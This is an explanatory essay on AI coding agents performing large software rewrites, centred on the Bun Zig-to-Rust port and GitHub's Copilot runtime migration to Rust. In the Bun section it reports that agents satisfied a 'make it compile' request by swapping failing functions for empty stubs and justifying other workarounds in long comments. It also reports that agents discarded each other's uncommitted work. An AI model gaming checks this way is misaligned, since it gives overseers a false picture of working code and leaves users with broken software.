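# Can AI coding agents carry out large architectural rewrites without a human who understands the system?

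## What a large rewrite involves and what an expert knows

A rewrite replaces most of an existing software system's code, all at once or in stages. Organisations do this when the same kind of fault keeps coming back, or when the system's structure makes every new feature slow to add. For most of the history of software, rewriting a large system took a team of programmers a year or more, and some of those projects were never finished.

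AI has reduced the work of writing the code. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how an Anthropic model translated 535,496 lines of code into another programming language in 11 days. Sumner, an Anthropic employee who had written the program's first version, directed the rewrite. Sumner's role raises the question of whether a rewrite on this scale still needs a domain expert, meaning someone who knows what a particular system does, why its makers built it that way and who depends on it.

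### How a coding agent works

A coding agent is a program wrapped around a large language model, which can only produce text by itself. As Willison explains in *How coding agents work*, this program, or harness, gives the model a list of tools it may use, such as reading a file, editing one or running a command. When the model writes a request for a tool in the agreed form, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. This repeats until the model signals that the task is done.

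The most useful tools for a rewrite are the compiler and the tests. A compiler turns source code into something a machine can run, and it rejects code that breaks the language's rules. A test runs part of the program on a fixed input and compares the result with a recorded answer. Suppose an agent renames a function and misses one of the places that call it. The compiler prints an error with the file and line number, the harness passes the message to the model, the model edits the line, and the agent compiles again. The agent handles failed tests the same way. Spotify's agent repeatedly compiles, tests and lints its code (linting is an automatic check for style and common mistakes), up to a set number of attempts. Willison writes in *What is agentic engineering?* that a model's output has limited value without the ability to run code.

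The model in this loop keeps nothing between calls, so the harness resends the conversation each time, and the model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. An agent's knowledge of a particular system therefore comes from the model's training, what the agent has read in the current session, and any notes that people or earlier sessions left in files. The loop also catches only the errors its checks can detect, so it misses code that compiles and passes every test but does the wrong thing.

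### Ports, redesigns and repeated edits

A hypothetical town library has run the same Python program for fifteen years. The program records loans and charges 25 cents for each day a book is late, up to $10, skipping Sundays because the library is shut. It charges nothing to accounts whose number starts with 9, and no comment in the code explains why. Every night it writes a file of unpaid fees, which the town's accounts office loads into its own system.

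A port is a rewrite in another language or on another framework that keeps the system's behaviour and, usually, its design. For example, the library might want its Python program in Rust, a language whose compiler catches more mistakes before the program runs. Each Python function would become a Rust function that does the same thing, and members would still pay the same fees.

Now suppose the town opens six branches and wants a loans program at each, with one central payments program. The old program marked a book as returned and charged the fee in one step, so nobody could see one without the other. The new programs send each other messages over a network, and messages sometimes go missing or arrive twice. A member who owes $2.00 might appear to owe nothing for a minute, or might end up owing $4.00. This is a redesign, which changes how a system is divided into parts or what those parts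 may assume about each other, and it can happen without a change of programming language. It needs a target architecture, which is a description of the parts, boundaries and rules the system should have afterwards, including a rule for handling messages that arrive twice.

A third kind of change looks bigger than the other two but is much easier. If 400 libraries each keep their own copy of the program, and Python is about to remove a date function they all use, somebody can work out the replacement once and apply it 400 times. Wright's *Large-Scale Changes* describes this practice at Google, where the biggest such changes have touched millions of references and most such changes have almost no effect on what the programs do. Spotify's *Coding Is No Longer the Constraint* reports that the company has accepted more than 2.5 million automated maintenance changes, most with no person involved,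 and that its latest Java migration across its backend services took three days.

Those totals are weak evidence about rewrites, because each edit is small and automated checks can test it separately. People also supply the understanding. Wright gives the job to the team that owns the component, because that team has domain knowledge that the component's users mostly lack. Spotify adds that its agents do measurably worse in its more fragmented codebases. A fifteen-year-old system that several generations of staff have patched is probably more like those codebases than like Spotify's standardised services.

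### The four jobs

Every rewrite, whoever does it, involves four jobs: choosing the goal, describing the current system and the intended one, making the change, and verifying the result.

Choosing the goal means deciding whether to rewrite at all, for what gain, and what may get worse in exchange. Rewriting in Rust won't help the library much if the real complaint is that branches can't share accounts. An expert has heard the complaints and knows which faults cost money. Even for its repeated edits, Google has experienced engineers and invited domain experts review each proposal, and Wright says they occasionally decide that a cleanup isn't worth doing.

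An agent can write much of the description by reading the code. It will find the Sunday rule and the rule about accounts starting with 9. But it won't learn from the code that those accounts belong to care homes under an agreement with the town council, or that the accounts office's system fails if the columns of the nightly file change order. The expert knows these things or knows whom to ask. In a redesign, the expert also has to say which oddities are commitments to someone and which are accidents that the new system can drop.

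The expert matters least during the change itself. A good Rust programmer who had never worked on the library could translate the fee calculation, and so can an agent. An expert might still save time by pointing out the parts where earlier changes went wrong.

An expert also helps with verification. McKeeman (1998) writes in *Differential Testing for Software* that good tests require deep knowledge of the system under test. For example, if one return in 5,000 comes from a care home, a random sample of 1,000 returns will contain none of them about 82% of the time, and a new program that wrongly bills care homes will pass. An expert would put one in deliberately. A coverage tool, which lists the lines of code that a test run never executed, would also flag the care-home rule, and an agent could then write a test for it. But the tool reports only on code, so it would not reveal the accounts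 office.

Besides the expert's knowledge of the system, a rewrite uses general programming skill, such as knowing that a payments program must cope with duplicate messages, and knowledge of the new language, such as how Rust handles memory. Models learn plenty of both in training, and a project can hire people who have them. Knowledge of the system is harder to replace. A newcomer can learn what the code does by reading it and may find the reasons in old bug reports, but often nobody has written down who relies on that behavior.

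Wright suggests that testing can make up for not having much of this knowledge. Google's operations engineers call a system a "haunted graveyard" when it is so old or obscure that nobody dares change it, and they deal with such systems by testing them. With thorough tests, Wright argues, engineers can change a system of any age and know whether they have broken it. But someone must first decide what results the tests should expect.

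### Oracles and differential testing

A library book due on Friday the 1st comes back ten days late, on Monday the 11th. The old program doesn't charge for the two Sundays in between, so the fine is 8 × 25 cents, or $2.00. The new Rust version lacks the Sunday rule and charges 10 × 25 cents, or $2.50. This is a regression, which means that something that worked before a change fails after it.

To notice the regression, a tester needs an oracle, any means of telling whether a program's output is right. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines an oracle as a partial function from tests to true or false, which means it gives no verdict for some tests. When nothing better exists, they write, the last resort is a person who knows the informal expectations and norms around the system.

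The old program can supply the expected results. Differential testing runs the old and new versions on the same inputs and compares their results, which would immediately reveal a difference such as $2.00 against $2.50. A computer can repeat the comparison for a million past returns. McKeeman developed the method on compilers at the computer maker DIGITAL, and listed replacing old software with a new implementation as one of the situations that call for it. Google's engineers have since adopted it widely. Gulzar, Zhu and Han surveyed 117 of them for *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing* and found that they valued it for checking unfamiliar components when they had no other way to tell whether the results were correct. The engineers used it alongside ordinary tests, and complained of slow runs and noisy results.

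An invariant is a condition that the rest of the code relies on always being true. In the library program, no fee is ever negative or above $10. Checking this invariant would miss the lost Sunday rule, since $2.00 and $2.50 both satisfy it, but it would catch a port that dropped the cap and charged $12.50 for 50 chargeable days. Programmers seldom write their invariants down, and Ernst, Cockrell and colleagues (2001), in *Dynamically Discovering Likely Program Invariants to Support Program Evolution*, attribute many of the errors introduced when code changes to this lack of documentation. Their tool, Daikon, watches a program run and lists the conditions that held every time. On a textbook program that adds up a list of numbers, it found a crucial condition that the textbook's author had left out. It also reported that the list always had between 7 and 13 entries, which was true only of the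 lists used in the tests.

Telling whether a pattern is a rule of the program or an accident of the test data requires some idea of what the program is for. People are not reliable at this either. Barr and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants misclassified half of the incorrect invariants that Daikon inferred for a set of Java programs.

The old version is a good oracle for a port because a port should change nothing. Now let the library cut its fee to 10 cents a day. For the same book the old program still prints $2.00, and the correct new answer is 8 × 10 cents, or $0.80. A faulty new program that forgets Sundays prints $1.00. Both differ from $2.00, and nothing in the old output separates the right one from the wrong one. Barr and colleagues put this in symbols. If D is the old oracle and ΔD holds the verdicts for whatever the change affects, the new oracle is

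- ΔD, for every case that the change touches;
- D, for every other case.

The old program supplies D. Somebody has to supply ΔD and decide what belongs to each. For example, the code can't settle whether the $10 cap still applies at the new rate, or whether care homes still pay nothing, though presumably they do. These decisions are harder in a redesign. The final fee should stay at $2.00, so it can be checked against the old program. But in the old program there was never a time when the book was back and the fee had not yet arrived, so its behaviour doesn't show what a member should see then.

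The oracle has limits even for a port. It covers only the inputs that somebody tries, and it is only as correct as the old version. McKeeman warns that an unchanged result is worth nothing unless someone knows that the original was correct. If the old program miscounts leap years, a faithful port will miscount them too and still pass. Some differences are harmless, but one that looks harmless may not be. The new program might list the unpaid fees in a different order, for example, and the accounts office might depend on the old order. Programmers call this Hyrum's law, after the same Hyrum Wright: with enough users, somebody will depend on every observable behaviour, whatever the documentation promises.

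### Spolsky's case against rewriting

The best-known argument against rewriting is Spolsky's *Things You Should Never Do, Part I* (2000). Netscape, a web browser company that was losing its market, had just released the first public beta of version 6.0, almost three years after version 4.0. Spolsky blamed the gap on Netscape's decision to rewrite its code from scratch, which he called the worst strategic mistake a software company can make.

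Spolsky argued that programmers think old code is a mess because reading code is harder than writing it. A simple function has grown to two pages, and nobody remembers why. The extra lines are bug fixes, such as one for computers short of memory and another for users who pull out a floppy disk while it is in use. Each bug took weeks of real use to surface, though its fix may be only two characters long. A company that throws the code away loses these fixes and spends years unable to respond to competitors. It also has no good reason to expect a better program, since the people who wrote the first one have probably moved on. Spolsky instead proposed repairing the architecture piece by piece in the existing code. This is refactoring, which the programmer Martin Fowler, quoted in *'Let's Rewrite It' in the Age of AI* (2025), describes as a series of small transformations that preserve behaviour.

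Landley (2007), in *Reply to "Things You Should Never Do, Part I"*, reduces the case against rewriting to two premises. Old code contains years of adaptation to strange real-world cases, recorded nowhere else, and the delay is too damaging for a company. Coding agents have greatly weakened the second premise. The engineer Charity Majors, quoted in Willison (2026), says that in 2025 code went from treasured to "disposable and regenerable". Engineer's Codex (2026), in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, reports that a core team of six rebuilt Shopify's Shop app in 12 weeks. A freeze of a few weeks is only a nuisance to a company that a three-year freeze can ruin. However, agents also reduce the work needed for the piecemeal repairs Spolsky recommends, so they don't settle the choice in favour of rewriting.

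The premise about buried knowledge has held up better. Engineer's Codex thinks rewrites suit agents because the existing application acts as a specification, but concedes that agents miss its hidden behaviour. *Maintainability in the age of coding agents* goes further, arguing that Spolsky's essay applies in full because old code has survived review, users and production loads that new code, however little it cost, has yet to face. Having a second agent review the first doesn't solve the problem, since someone must still specify what the system should do.

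That objection is stronger against a redesign than against a port. Spolsky was writing about teams that threw the old code away and started again. In a port, an agent can go through the old code line by line and carry over the bug fixes, and differential testing can quickly replay years of recorded use against the result. Nobody needs to know why the fixes were made. An agent can copy the rule about accounts starting with 9 without any information about the care homes. But if a redesign gives every member a new account number, somebody has to know what the 9 was for.

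## Bun: a port led by the system's author

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside the web browser, most often on servers. It also installs packages, runs tests and bundles source files. It imitates Node.js, an older program for the same job, so that it can run software written for Node.js. People download Bun more than 22 million times a month. Jarred Sumner spent a year writing the first version in the programming language Zig. In May 2026 he directed the coding agents that ported Bun's half a million lines of code to Rust.

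Anthropic has owned Bun since December 2025, and its coding agent, Claude Code, runs on Bun. Sumner used a pre-release version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 for much of the port. Most of the published figures therefore come from an Anthropic employee describing the company's model working on the company's software. But Bun is open source, so outsiders can inspect the code, commits and bug reports, and some have done so.

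### Why Rust

A program has to release each piece of memory when it has finished with it. Using memory after releasing it is called a use-after-free, and releasing it twice is called a double-free. Either can crash the program. If the program never releases the memory, it has a memory leak, and its memory use can grow until the machine runs out.

JavaScript's garbage collector automatically frees memory that is no longer in use, while a Zig programmer has to write the code to free it. Bun has to handle both because it constantly passes data between its users' JavaScript and its own Zig code, and Sumner thinks no language really suits this mixture. He lists 13 bugs that the team fixed in version 1.3.14. In one of them, a user's program resets a compression stream while a background thread is still writing to it, and the thread keeps using memory that Bun has already freed.

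Sumner says the team was already looking hard for such bugs. It ran the tests under a memory checker on every commit and fuzzed Bun around the clock, feeding it machine-generated inputs to see whether any crashed it. But these methods find a mistake only after someone has made it, and fuzzing usually finds it after the code has gone into the main version. Sumner wanted to rule out whole classes of mistakes earlier.

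The existing plan was to keep Zig and enforce strict rules about which code releases which memory, using wrappers that count how many parts of the program still need a piece of memory. The team had written some of these wrappers, but Sumner found them clumsy, and they offered no guarantees. C++, which makes up about a fifth of Bun, releases memory automatically but still lets a programmer keep the address of memory that has been released. Rust also releases memory automatically, and its compiler rejects code that could use the memory afterwards, except in passages the programmer marks as unsafe.

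Sumner had thought a port to Rust was out of the question because he expected it to take a small team a year, with no fixes or new features in the meantime. He set aside a week to see whether Anthropic's new model could do it, though he didn't expect it to work. After a few days, most of the tests were passing and the Rust code closely resembled the Zig code, so he decided to merge it.

### Two guides and a trial run

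Before any agent wrote code, Sumner decided to replace everything at once and to keep the old architecture. He had started Bun in 2021 by porting another program from Go to Zig by hand, and had concluded that a port in stages fills up with temporary code. The Rust was to look as if a machine had translated the Zig line by line, and any tidying could wait until after the release. Keeping the architecture meant that nobody had to design a new one, every new file had an old one to compare it with, and the team would still recognise its own program.

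He then spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's usual Zig patterns in Rust. Claude wrote up the results in a file called PORTING.md, which the translating agents had to follow.

Rust also requires information that the Zig code didn't state. In Zig a pointer is an address, and the code around it may not show which part of the program will release the memory there, or when. Rust's compiler needs the lifetime of each stored reference, meaning how long the memory behind it stays valid. Sumner had agents read every field of every data structure in the codebase and trace how the program used it. In complicated cases, one agent proposed a lifetime, two others looked for mistakes, and the corrected version went into a table called LIFETIMES.tsv.

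Agents therefore did much of the work of describing the old system. They wrote down facts about memory that the Zig programmers had kept in their heads or worked out again each time. Other agents checked the two files for contradictions between them, and Sumner read both.

The trial run covered three of the 1,448 Zig files. For each file, one agent wrote the translation, two checked it against the original and the guides, and a fourth applied their corrections. A mistake in the guides is much easier to fix after three files than after hundreds have repeated it.

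### Adversarial review

The rest of the port used the same division of labour. An implementer wrote the code, at least two reviewers looked for faults in it, and a fixer applied what they found. Sumner calls this adversarial review. Each reviewer worked in a separate context, where it saw the change but not the implementer's reasoning, and was instructed to assume that the code was wrong. Sumner compares this with human code review, in which somebody else should check the code because an author who wants to merge it may overlook its problems.

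One bug that the reviewers caught concerned the way Bun closes its connection to another program that it has started. In the translated code, a kind of Rust value called a Box owned the memory for the connection. Rust releases a Box's memory automatically at the end of the block of code that holds it. Bun relies on libuv, a library written in C, to close such connections, and libuv doesn't close them straight away. It keeps the memory's address, does the work on its next cycle, and then calls a function in Bun that releases the memory. Events would have run in this order:

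1. Bun asks libuv to close the connection.
2. The block ends, and Rust releases the memory.
3. On its next cycle, libuv uses the memory that Rust has released.
4. Libuv calls Bun's function, which releases the same memory again.

The third step is a use-after-free and the fourth is a double-free, the kinds of bug Sumner had chosen Rust to prevent. The code still compiled because the Rust compiler can't check what a C library does with an address. The translation had introduced the bug, since Zig never frees memory automatically. The fix was to make Rust give up ownership of the memory, so that only the function libuv calls would free it.

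A reviewer had to know how libuv and Rust behave to find this bug, but didn't need to know Bun's history. Sumner shows three such catches and says there were many more. The reviewers missed at least 19 mistakes, but he doesn't give the total or say how many of their objections were wrong, so we can't work out their success rate from his account.

### From 1,448 files to six platforms

The full translation went wrong within two minutes because many agents were sharing one copy of the code and undoing each other's changes. One agent used Git, the tool that records changes, to set aside all uncommitted work in the folder. Another agent brought set-aside work back, and then an agent ran a command that throws uncommitted work away. The disk was too small to give each agent its own copy, so Sumner had Claude rewrite the instructions to forbid every Git command except committing a named file, along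 with anything slow, such as compiling. He then divided the agents among four copies, with 16 agents in each.

These 64 agents wrote up to about 1,300 lines a minute. The port's commit log, which Sumner published hour by hour, shows more than 750,000 lines added by 4 p.m. on 4 May, the second of the 11 days. None of the code worked yet, and making it work took most of the remaining time.

The worst compiler errors came from Sumner's change to the program's structure. The Zig version compiled as one unit, in which any file could refer to any other. He wanted to divide the Rust version into about 100 units, called crates, to make it compile faster, but Rust doesn't allow two crates to depend on each other. He had tried to remove these circular dependencies before the port began, but not thoroughly enough. One group of agents worked out and recorded where each piece of the affected code belonged,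 and another group moved it. This was the closest the port came to a redesign, and agents made many of the detailed decisions within a plan that Sumner had set.

Once the tangles were gone, the compiler could report the remaining errors, about 16,000 of them. A workflow, meaning a script that starts agents in a fixed order, sorted the errors by crate and divided them among the agents. Sumner had asked for crates that compiled, and some agents met that request by replacing functions that wouldn't compile with empty stubs. They also wrote suspiciously long comments to justify other workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem largely went away within a few hours. Throughout the port, he corrected the instructions that produced bad code instead of repairing the code by hand.

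Smoke tests came next, which check only whether a program starts and does something simple. The new Bun crashed as soon as it started. The agents worked through its commands one at a time until it could run a test file, then began on the test files, about 100 at a time. Some of these tests write gigabytes to disk or start 10,000 processes, and the machine ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

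Bun's team writes its tests in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript that Bun runs, so the tests for the Zig version could also check the Rust version without translation. On Linux they make 1,386,826 assertions, each comparing a result with the expected one. The team's servers run the tests on Linux, macOS and Windows, each on two kinds of processor. In the first full runs 972 test files failed, and two days later 23 did. All the tests passed on Linux a day and a half after that, and on Windows on 11 May. Failures kept recurring on one platform or another until the early hours of 14 May, when all six combinations passed in the same build and Sumner merged the port.

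Even a port can need some judgement about its tests. One test gave Bun a configuration file with 25,000 levels of nesting and expected an error, because the Zig version ran out of room on the stack, the memory a program uses to keep track of unfinished function calls. The Rust version failed the test because it used less of the stack and read the file successfully. This was an improvement, but somebody had to decide that the difference was acceptable.

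The finished change added 1,009,272 lines. The model usage would cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices. Sumner estimates that the port would have taken three engineers who knew the code well a year, but says the team would never have spent that long on it and would have kept fixing bugs one by one instead.

### What Sumner contributed

Sumner chose the goal himself, based on years of bug reports. He shared the work of description with the agents, which wrote nearly all the code. For most of the 11 days, he read their output and looked for signs that a workflow was going wrong.

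Several of Sumner's most useful interventions didn't depend on knowing Bun. Any experienced engineer would have stopped agents from discarding each other's work and objected to empty functions. Before merging, he also checked that the tests were really running, since a skipped test can't fail. This was a sensible precaution with agents that had already emptied out functions to satisfy the compiler. Willison (2026) called the port "an extremely sophisticated piece of agentic engineering", and much of the sophistication was in managing the agents.

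His knowledge of Bun mattered more at the beginning and the end. In the three hours of discussion, he could say which Zig patterns the codebase used and what they were for. When he later compared Zig and Rust files side by side, he could quickly see whether they did the same thing. He read much of the code this way, though not all of it, and checked whether the reviewing agents were catching real discrepancies. He was also in a good position to judge how far to trust the tests.

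The tests contain a great deal of expert knowledge. Over five years, people who understood Bun wrote down what it should do in tens of thousands of cases, and the agents could use all of that without asking anyone. Bun also imitates Node.js, so its team can run many of the tests that Node.js developers wrote. Few old business systems have anything comparable. Nobody has run the same port without Sumner, so it is hard to say how much worse it would have gone. But a newcomer would have started with the same tests and 1,448 files.

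### Regressions that passed every test

By July the team knew of 19 regressions from the port and had fixed them all. Sumner traces most of them to code that looks the same in both languages and behaves differently. The clearest example involves an assertion inside the program itself, a line that stops the program if some condition is false. Simplified, the two versions were:

```
assert(insert_stale(file) == expected)           // Zig
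debug_assert!(insert_stale(file) == expected)    // Rust
```

The function `insert_stale` returns a value and also adds a file to the list that Bun uses for hot reloading, which updates a web page in the browser as soon as a developer edits the code. In Zig, `assert` is an ordinary function, so the program calls `insert_stale` first to get the value to pass to it. In Rust, `debug_assert!` runs only in debug builds, which developers use to look for faults. The compiler removes the whole line, including the call to `insert_stale`, from the release build that users get. As a result, hot reloading worked in the debug build but failed in the release build for some projects that used React, a library for building web pages.

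A reviewer comparing the two lines would see an assertion translated as an assertion, and evidently no test exercised this case in a release build either. Again, someone who knew Rust well but little about Bun could have found the bug by searching for every `debug_assert!` with a function call inside.

Another regression came from a leftover placeholder. Bun keeps long filenames in blocks of memory, and the Zig version made room for 2,048 in each block. In the Rust version, an agent had put 64, with a comment that a later phase would supply the real value, but none did. This reduced the number of such filenames Bun could hold from 8.4 million to about 270,000, which was too few for some real projects. Sumner had tried to eliminate stopgaps like this, but the tests didn't catch this one because they never used enough filenames.

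The smaller number also exposed an old bug. The Zig code had an off-by-one error that made it reach one place past the end of a list when the list was full. Projects had hardly ever filled the list before the port, but afterward they did. The team had built the Zig version for macOS and Linux without the checks that catch such errors. Rust keeps these checks, so Bun stopped with an error message where the old version would have written to memory it shouldn't touch.

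Other regressions were less serious. For instance, when Bun listed packages that a user could update, it printed the name `oxfmt` as `oxfmtr` because the new code handled colour markers at a different time.

### Kelley's objection

The best-known technical criticism of the port came from Andrew Kelley, the creator of Zig, a day after Sumner's post. Kelley isn't neutral either, since Bun was one of the best-known programs written in Zig and used to give the Zig Software Foundation $60,000 a year. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) admits that he hadn't believed the technology was ready for such a port, and that Sumner pulled it off. But he questions why anyone should trust the tests, arguing that if they were good enough to validate a million lines of unreviewed Rust, they should have caught the bugs in the Zig version that made Sumner want to leave Zig.

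A port only has to match the old program, faults included. If the Zig version leaked memory in some rare case and the Rust version does too, users are no worse off, and a test suite that misses the leak hasn't missed a regression. The tests need to detect differences between the two versions, but not every fault they share.

The old bugs are also a poor guide to how good the tests are, because developers fix whatever the tests catch before users see it. Suppose, for illustration, that Bun's programmers made 10,000 mistakes in Zig over the years and the tests caught 99% of them. The old bugs would then be the 100 mistakes that the tests missed. If the port introduced 2,000 mistakes and the tests caught the same share, 20 would remain. The real rates are unknown, but 972 failing test files suggest that the suite was very good at detecting mistakes in translation.

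Kelley is still right that some mistakes would get through, and 19 did. His objection is strongest for mistakes that depend on unusual timing, such as the connection that libuv closes too late. Bun's tests had missed bugs like these for years, and a port can easily add new ones. For these bugs, evidence that the code is correct has to come from other sources, such as the Rust compiler, the reviewing agents or fuzzing. Sumner never relied on the tests alone, and by his account two agents reviewed every line before it went in. Calling the code "unreviewed" is fair only in the sense that no person read all of it.

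The team has since added a check that answers the objection more directly. *Bun 1.4* (Sumner, ciro and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Claude Code session ran continuously, fuzzing the new version and comparing its output with that of version 1.3.14 and of Node.js. This differential testing covers cases for which nobody has written a test. Using two reference programs also helps show whether the port introduced a fault. If the new Bun differs from the old one, the port may have broken something, whereas if both versions differ from Node.js, the fault is probably older. The team could have run such a comparison before the merge, but the account of those 11 days doesn't mention one.

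Kelley also disputes how much of the improvement came from Rust. Bun became 2% to 5% faster, and Sumner credits a technique that optimises code across language boundaries. Kelley replies that Zig had supported this technique for as long as Bun had existed. The program also became smaller, but Kelley says the same work would have shrunk the Zig version too. He seems at least partly right about size, because Sumner blames much of the excess on the team's overuse of one Zig feature, and the macOS version of Bun 1.4 was about 1 MB larger than its predecessor. Kelley adds that Sumner left out how long the Rust version takes to compile. The Zig compiler, which has about 600,000 lines, builds in 16 seconds.

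They also disagree about fuzzing. Kelley says that Bun's team said on calls with his team that it wasn't fuzzing anything. The two men may be talking about different periods.

Kelley thinks that projects get rid of bugs by spending time on them, whatever the language, and that Bun's team hadn't spent enough. Sumner's best evidence to the contrary is a leak of about 3 MB each time a program ran Bun's bundler. After 2,000 builds, the old version was using 6,745 MB of memory and the new one 609 MB. The team had tried to fix the leak in Zig but didn't merge the attempt because, without automatic memory release, nobody could be confident that it was right. By July, Sumner had counted 128 bugs in version 1.3.14 that the Rust version no longer had. That total includes fixes that people and agents made after the port, so it overstates the effect of switching to Rust.

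### Security findings and later releases

*Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) summarises a bug report about the new code that Hacker News readers were discussing two days after the merge. A function for storing file paths discarded the information about how long each path's memory would last. Other code could then hold a reference to memory that Bun had already released, even if that code contained nothing marked as unsafe. Rust programmers count on this being impossible, and that guarantee was the reason for choosing Rust. The proposed fix marked the function as unsafe, which warns programmers to take care when calling it. According to the report, the code also failed under Miri, a tool that runs Rust programs and detects violations of the memory rules.

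A line-by-line port was likely to bring such problems because the Zig code managed memory in ways that Rust's compiler can't check. In July, about 27,000 of Bun's 780,000 lines of Rust were in unsafe blocks. Sumner expects the number to fall as the team rewrites that code in a more natural Rust style, but Bun will always need some unsafe code to call C and C++ libraries. By July, the team was also running Miri on a growing part of the program.

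In the week of the merge, the team also patched 36 security holes that an attacker could reach, according to *Bun's Rust rewrite hardens runtime, HTTP, and installs* (2026), a digest of that week's commits. The digest doesn't separate the holes the port introduced from those already in the Zig code. By July, an Anthropic security tool had reviewed the code 11 times, and the team had dealt with its findings. Fuzzing had run Bun's parsers, which read files in various formats, 100 billion times and led to about 15 proposed fixes. Agents wrote those fixes and people reviewed them.

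Outside users had already begun testing the port. Prisma, which makes database tools, ran a script that made the old version, 1.3.14, leak memory. Memory use passed 900 MiB after about 96 rounds, while the Rust version ran for 4,096 rounds and never went much above 118 MiB. Prisma's database connections had also locked up whenever it restored a paused server, but they recovered in its tests of the Rust version. Prisma was about to launch a product on Bun and wanted the port to succeed, but anyone can repeat the leak test. Claude Code switched to the Rust version on 17 June. Sumner reports that Claude Code then started 10% faster on Linux and that hardly anyone noticed the change.

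The first stable Rust release, Bun 1.4, came out on 20 August. The agents got every test passing in 11 days. Reaching a release that the team would recommend to everyone took another 14 weeks, though the team was also adding features during that time.

Two weeks later, *Bun v1.4.1* (Sumner, 2026) listed fixes for 202 issues, at least 14 of them labeled as regressions in 1.4.0. Web requests with a time limit of four seconds or less could time out too early, for instance, and a command for deleting a folder and its contents failed with an error. The notes don't identify which of the 14 came from the port, and some clearly have other causes. On macOS, for example, Bun stopped finding certain addresses on private networks, probably because the team had rewritten that feature for 1.4. So the July count of 19 is probably too low, but nobody outside the team can say by how much.

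One of the 14 illustrates Hyrum's law. A JavaScript list can contain itself, and older versions of Bun treated the inner copy as empty when converting such a list to text. Sumner and colleagues record that Bun 1.4, after an update to its JavaScript engine, raised an error instead, as the official definition of JavaScript requires. This broke part of three.js, a widely used 3D graphics library, and Bun 1.4.1 restored the old behaviour.

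Version 1.4.1 also fixed a security flaw: when a program fetched a web page securely, Bun could check the site's certificate against a name supplied by the program instead of the name in the address. Sumner called this an insecure default and urged people to upgrade if their programs take that name from users. He didn't connect it with the port. The next release, 1.4.2, fixed a memory leak and a fault that stopped some bundled programs from loading. Both regressions dated from 1.4.1, according to Bun's notes. They came from ordinary development on the Rust code, months after the port.

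## Two Microsoft runtimes rewritten in Rust while in use

GitHub, the code-hosting company that Microsoft owns, replaced the software behind Copilot, its coding agent, piece by piece and kept releasing new versions throughout, whereas Bun's new code went in all at once. In about 14.5 weeks, coding agents turned the program from TypeScript into more than 800,000 lines of Rust. Toub (2026), the engineer who directed them, argues in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* that nobody could have afforded a rewrite of this size before agents.

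Another Microsoft team moved a live service from Python to Rust later that year. Most of what we know about both ports comes from Microsoft, which sells the kind of coding agent that did the work.

### The Copilot runtime

The Copilot runtime is the harness around Copilot's language models. Products that use it include the command-line version of Copilot and the editors VS Code and Visual Studio (Jovanović, *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, 2026). Other companies can build on it through a software development kit (SDK) that lets programs written in any of six languages call the runtime. According to GitHub's *Copilot SDK is now generally available* (2026), developers had used the SDK for internal tools and for features they offer their own customers.

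The SDK became generally available on 2 June and Toub's post appeared in mid-September, so outsiders were probably relying on the runtime during most of the port. Toub couldn't ask all of them which details of its behaviour they depended on.

### Replacing one piece at a time

The old runtime's TypeScript was converted to JavaScript, which ran on Node.js. Node.js has an interface, N-API, that lets JavaScript call code compiled from another language. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that GitHub used N-API to connect the old and new code during the port.

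The town library could move its loans program from Python to Rust in a similar way, starting with the late fees:

1. An agent writes a Rust function that calculates the fee.
2. It adds joining code, which converts the dates and account number from Python's format to Rust's and converts the answer back.
3. It replaces the body of the old Python function with a call to the new one. The rest of the program still calls the same function and gets the same answer.
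4. The library tests the mixed program and puts it into use.
5. The agent moves the next piece. When two neighbouring pieces are both in Rust, they can call each other directly, and the joining code between them can go.

The Copilot port took 128 pull requests, which are proposed changes that other people can test and review before merging. Downie (2026), in *Making the migration affordable*, notes that the existing end-to-end tests ran against the new code throughout. These tests use the whole program as a user would, so they work whether a piece is in TypeScript, in Rust or partway through the port.

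Toub also divided large pieces of the work among several agents. One agent session could start others, and each had its own branch of the code in its own folder, which Git calls a worktree. This avoided the trouble that Bun's agents had in a shared folder. Fifteen child sessions worked on the part of the runtime that coordinates sessions.

Changes that work on separate branches can still fail when the branches are merged. Suppose one agent changes the library's fee function to return cents instead of dollars and updates every call to it on its own branch, while another agent adds a new call that expects dollars. Both branches pass their tests, but after the merge a member who owes $2.00 gets a bill for $200. Rust's compiler won't catch the error if both amounts are plain numbers, so a person or an agent has to test the merged version.

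By 28 August, Copilot's command-line tool was running on the Rust runtime. GitHub (2026) announced that day that the tool had become significantly faster, though its terminal interface was still written in TypeScript.

### How much faster

Jovanović reports that in GitHub's benchmarks, the Rust runtime was 3 to 6 times faster out-of-process and 6 to 21 times faster in-process. Out-of-process means that the runtime is a separate program. This is the default according to GitHub's documentation for the Rust version of the SDK, and an application using it starts Copilot's command-line tool and exchanges messages with it. In-process, which developers have to opt in to, means that the application loads the runtime into its own memory and calls it directly, without starting a second program or passing messages.

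The lower range better measures what the port itself achieved. The higher one probably combines the gain from Rust with the gain from removing the boundary between two programs, which is a small redesign. The redesign also means that a runtime crash may bring down the application, because the two share memory. If the runtime is a separate program and crashes, the application can start another.

An agent spends much of its time waiting for the model, so neither range means that Copilot finishes a task several times sooner. Suppose a task takes 60 seconds and the runtime accounts for 6 of them. A runtime six times faster cuts those 6 seconds to 1, so the task takes 55 seconds, about 8% less. The savings matter more to a company that runs thousands of sessions on its own servers and pays for the computing time.

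### "Just one engineer"

GitHub promoted the port on X as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents". Jovanović, who had titled a video with much the same line, considers it true only in a narrow sense. Toub drove the port, but teammates reviewed the work and built the SDK bindings, the code through which other languages call the runtime. Downie adds that engineers also helped with the builds and with connecting the two languages.

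Toub, whom Downie quotes, is more careful than the promotion. He says a single developer "primarily" completed a project that would once have taken a whole team a year or two. The rest of the team kept adding to the runtime during the port, which made it harder. But they knew the program from working on it every day, so they had a chance to notice if an agent misunderstood some odd piece of TypeScript.

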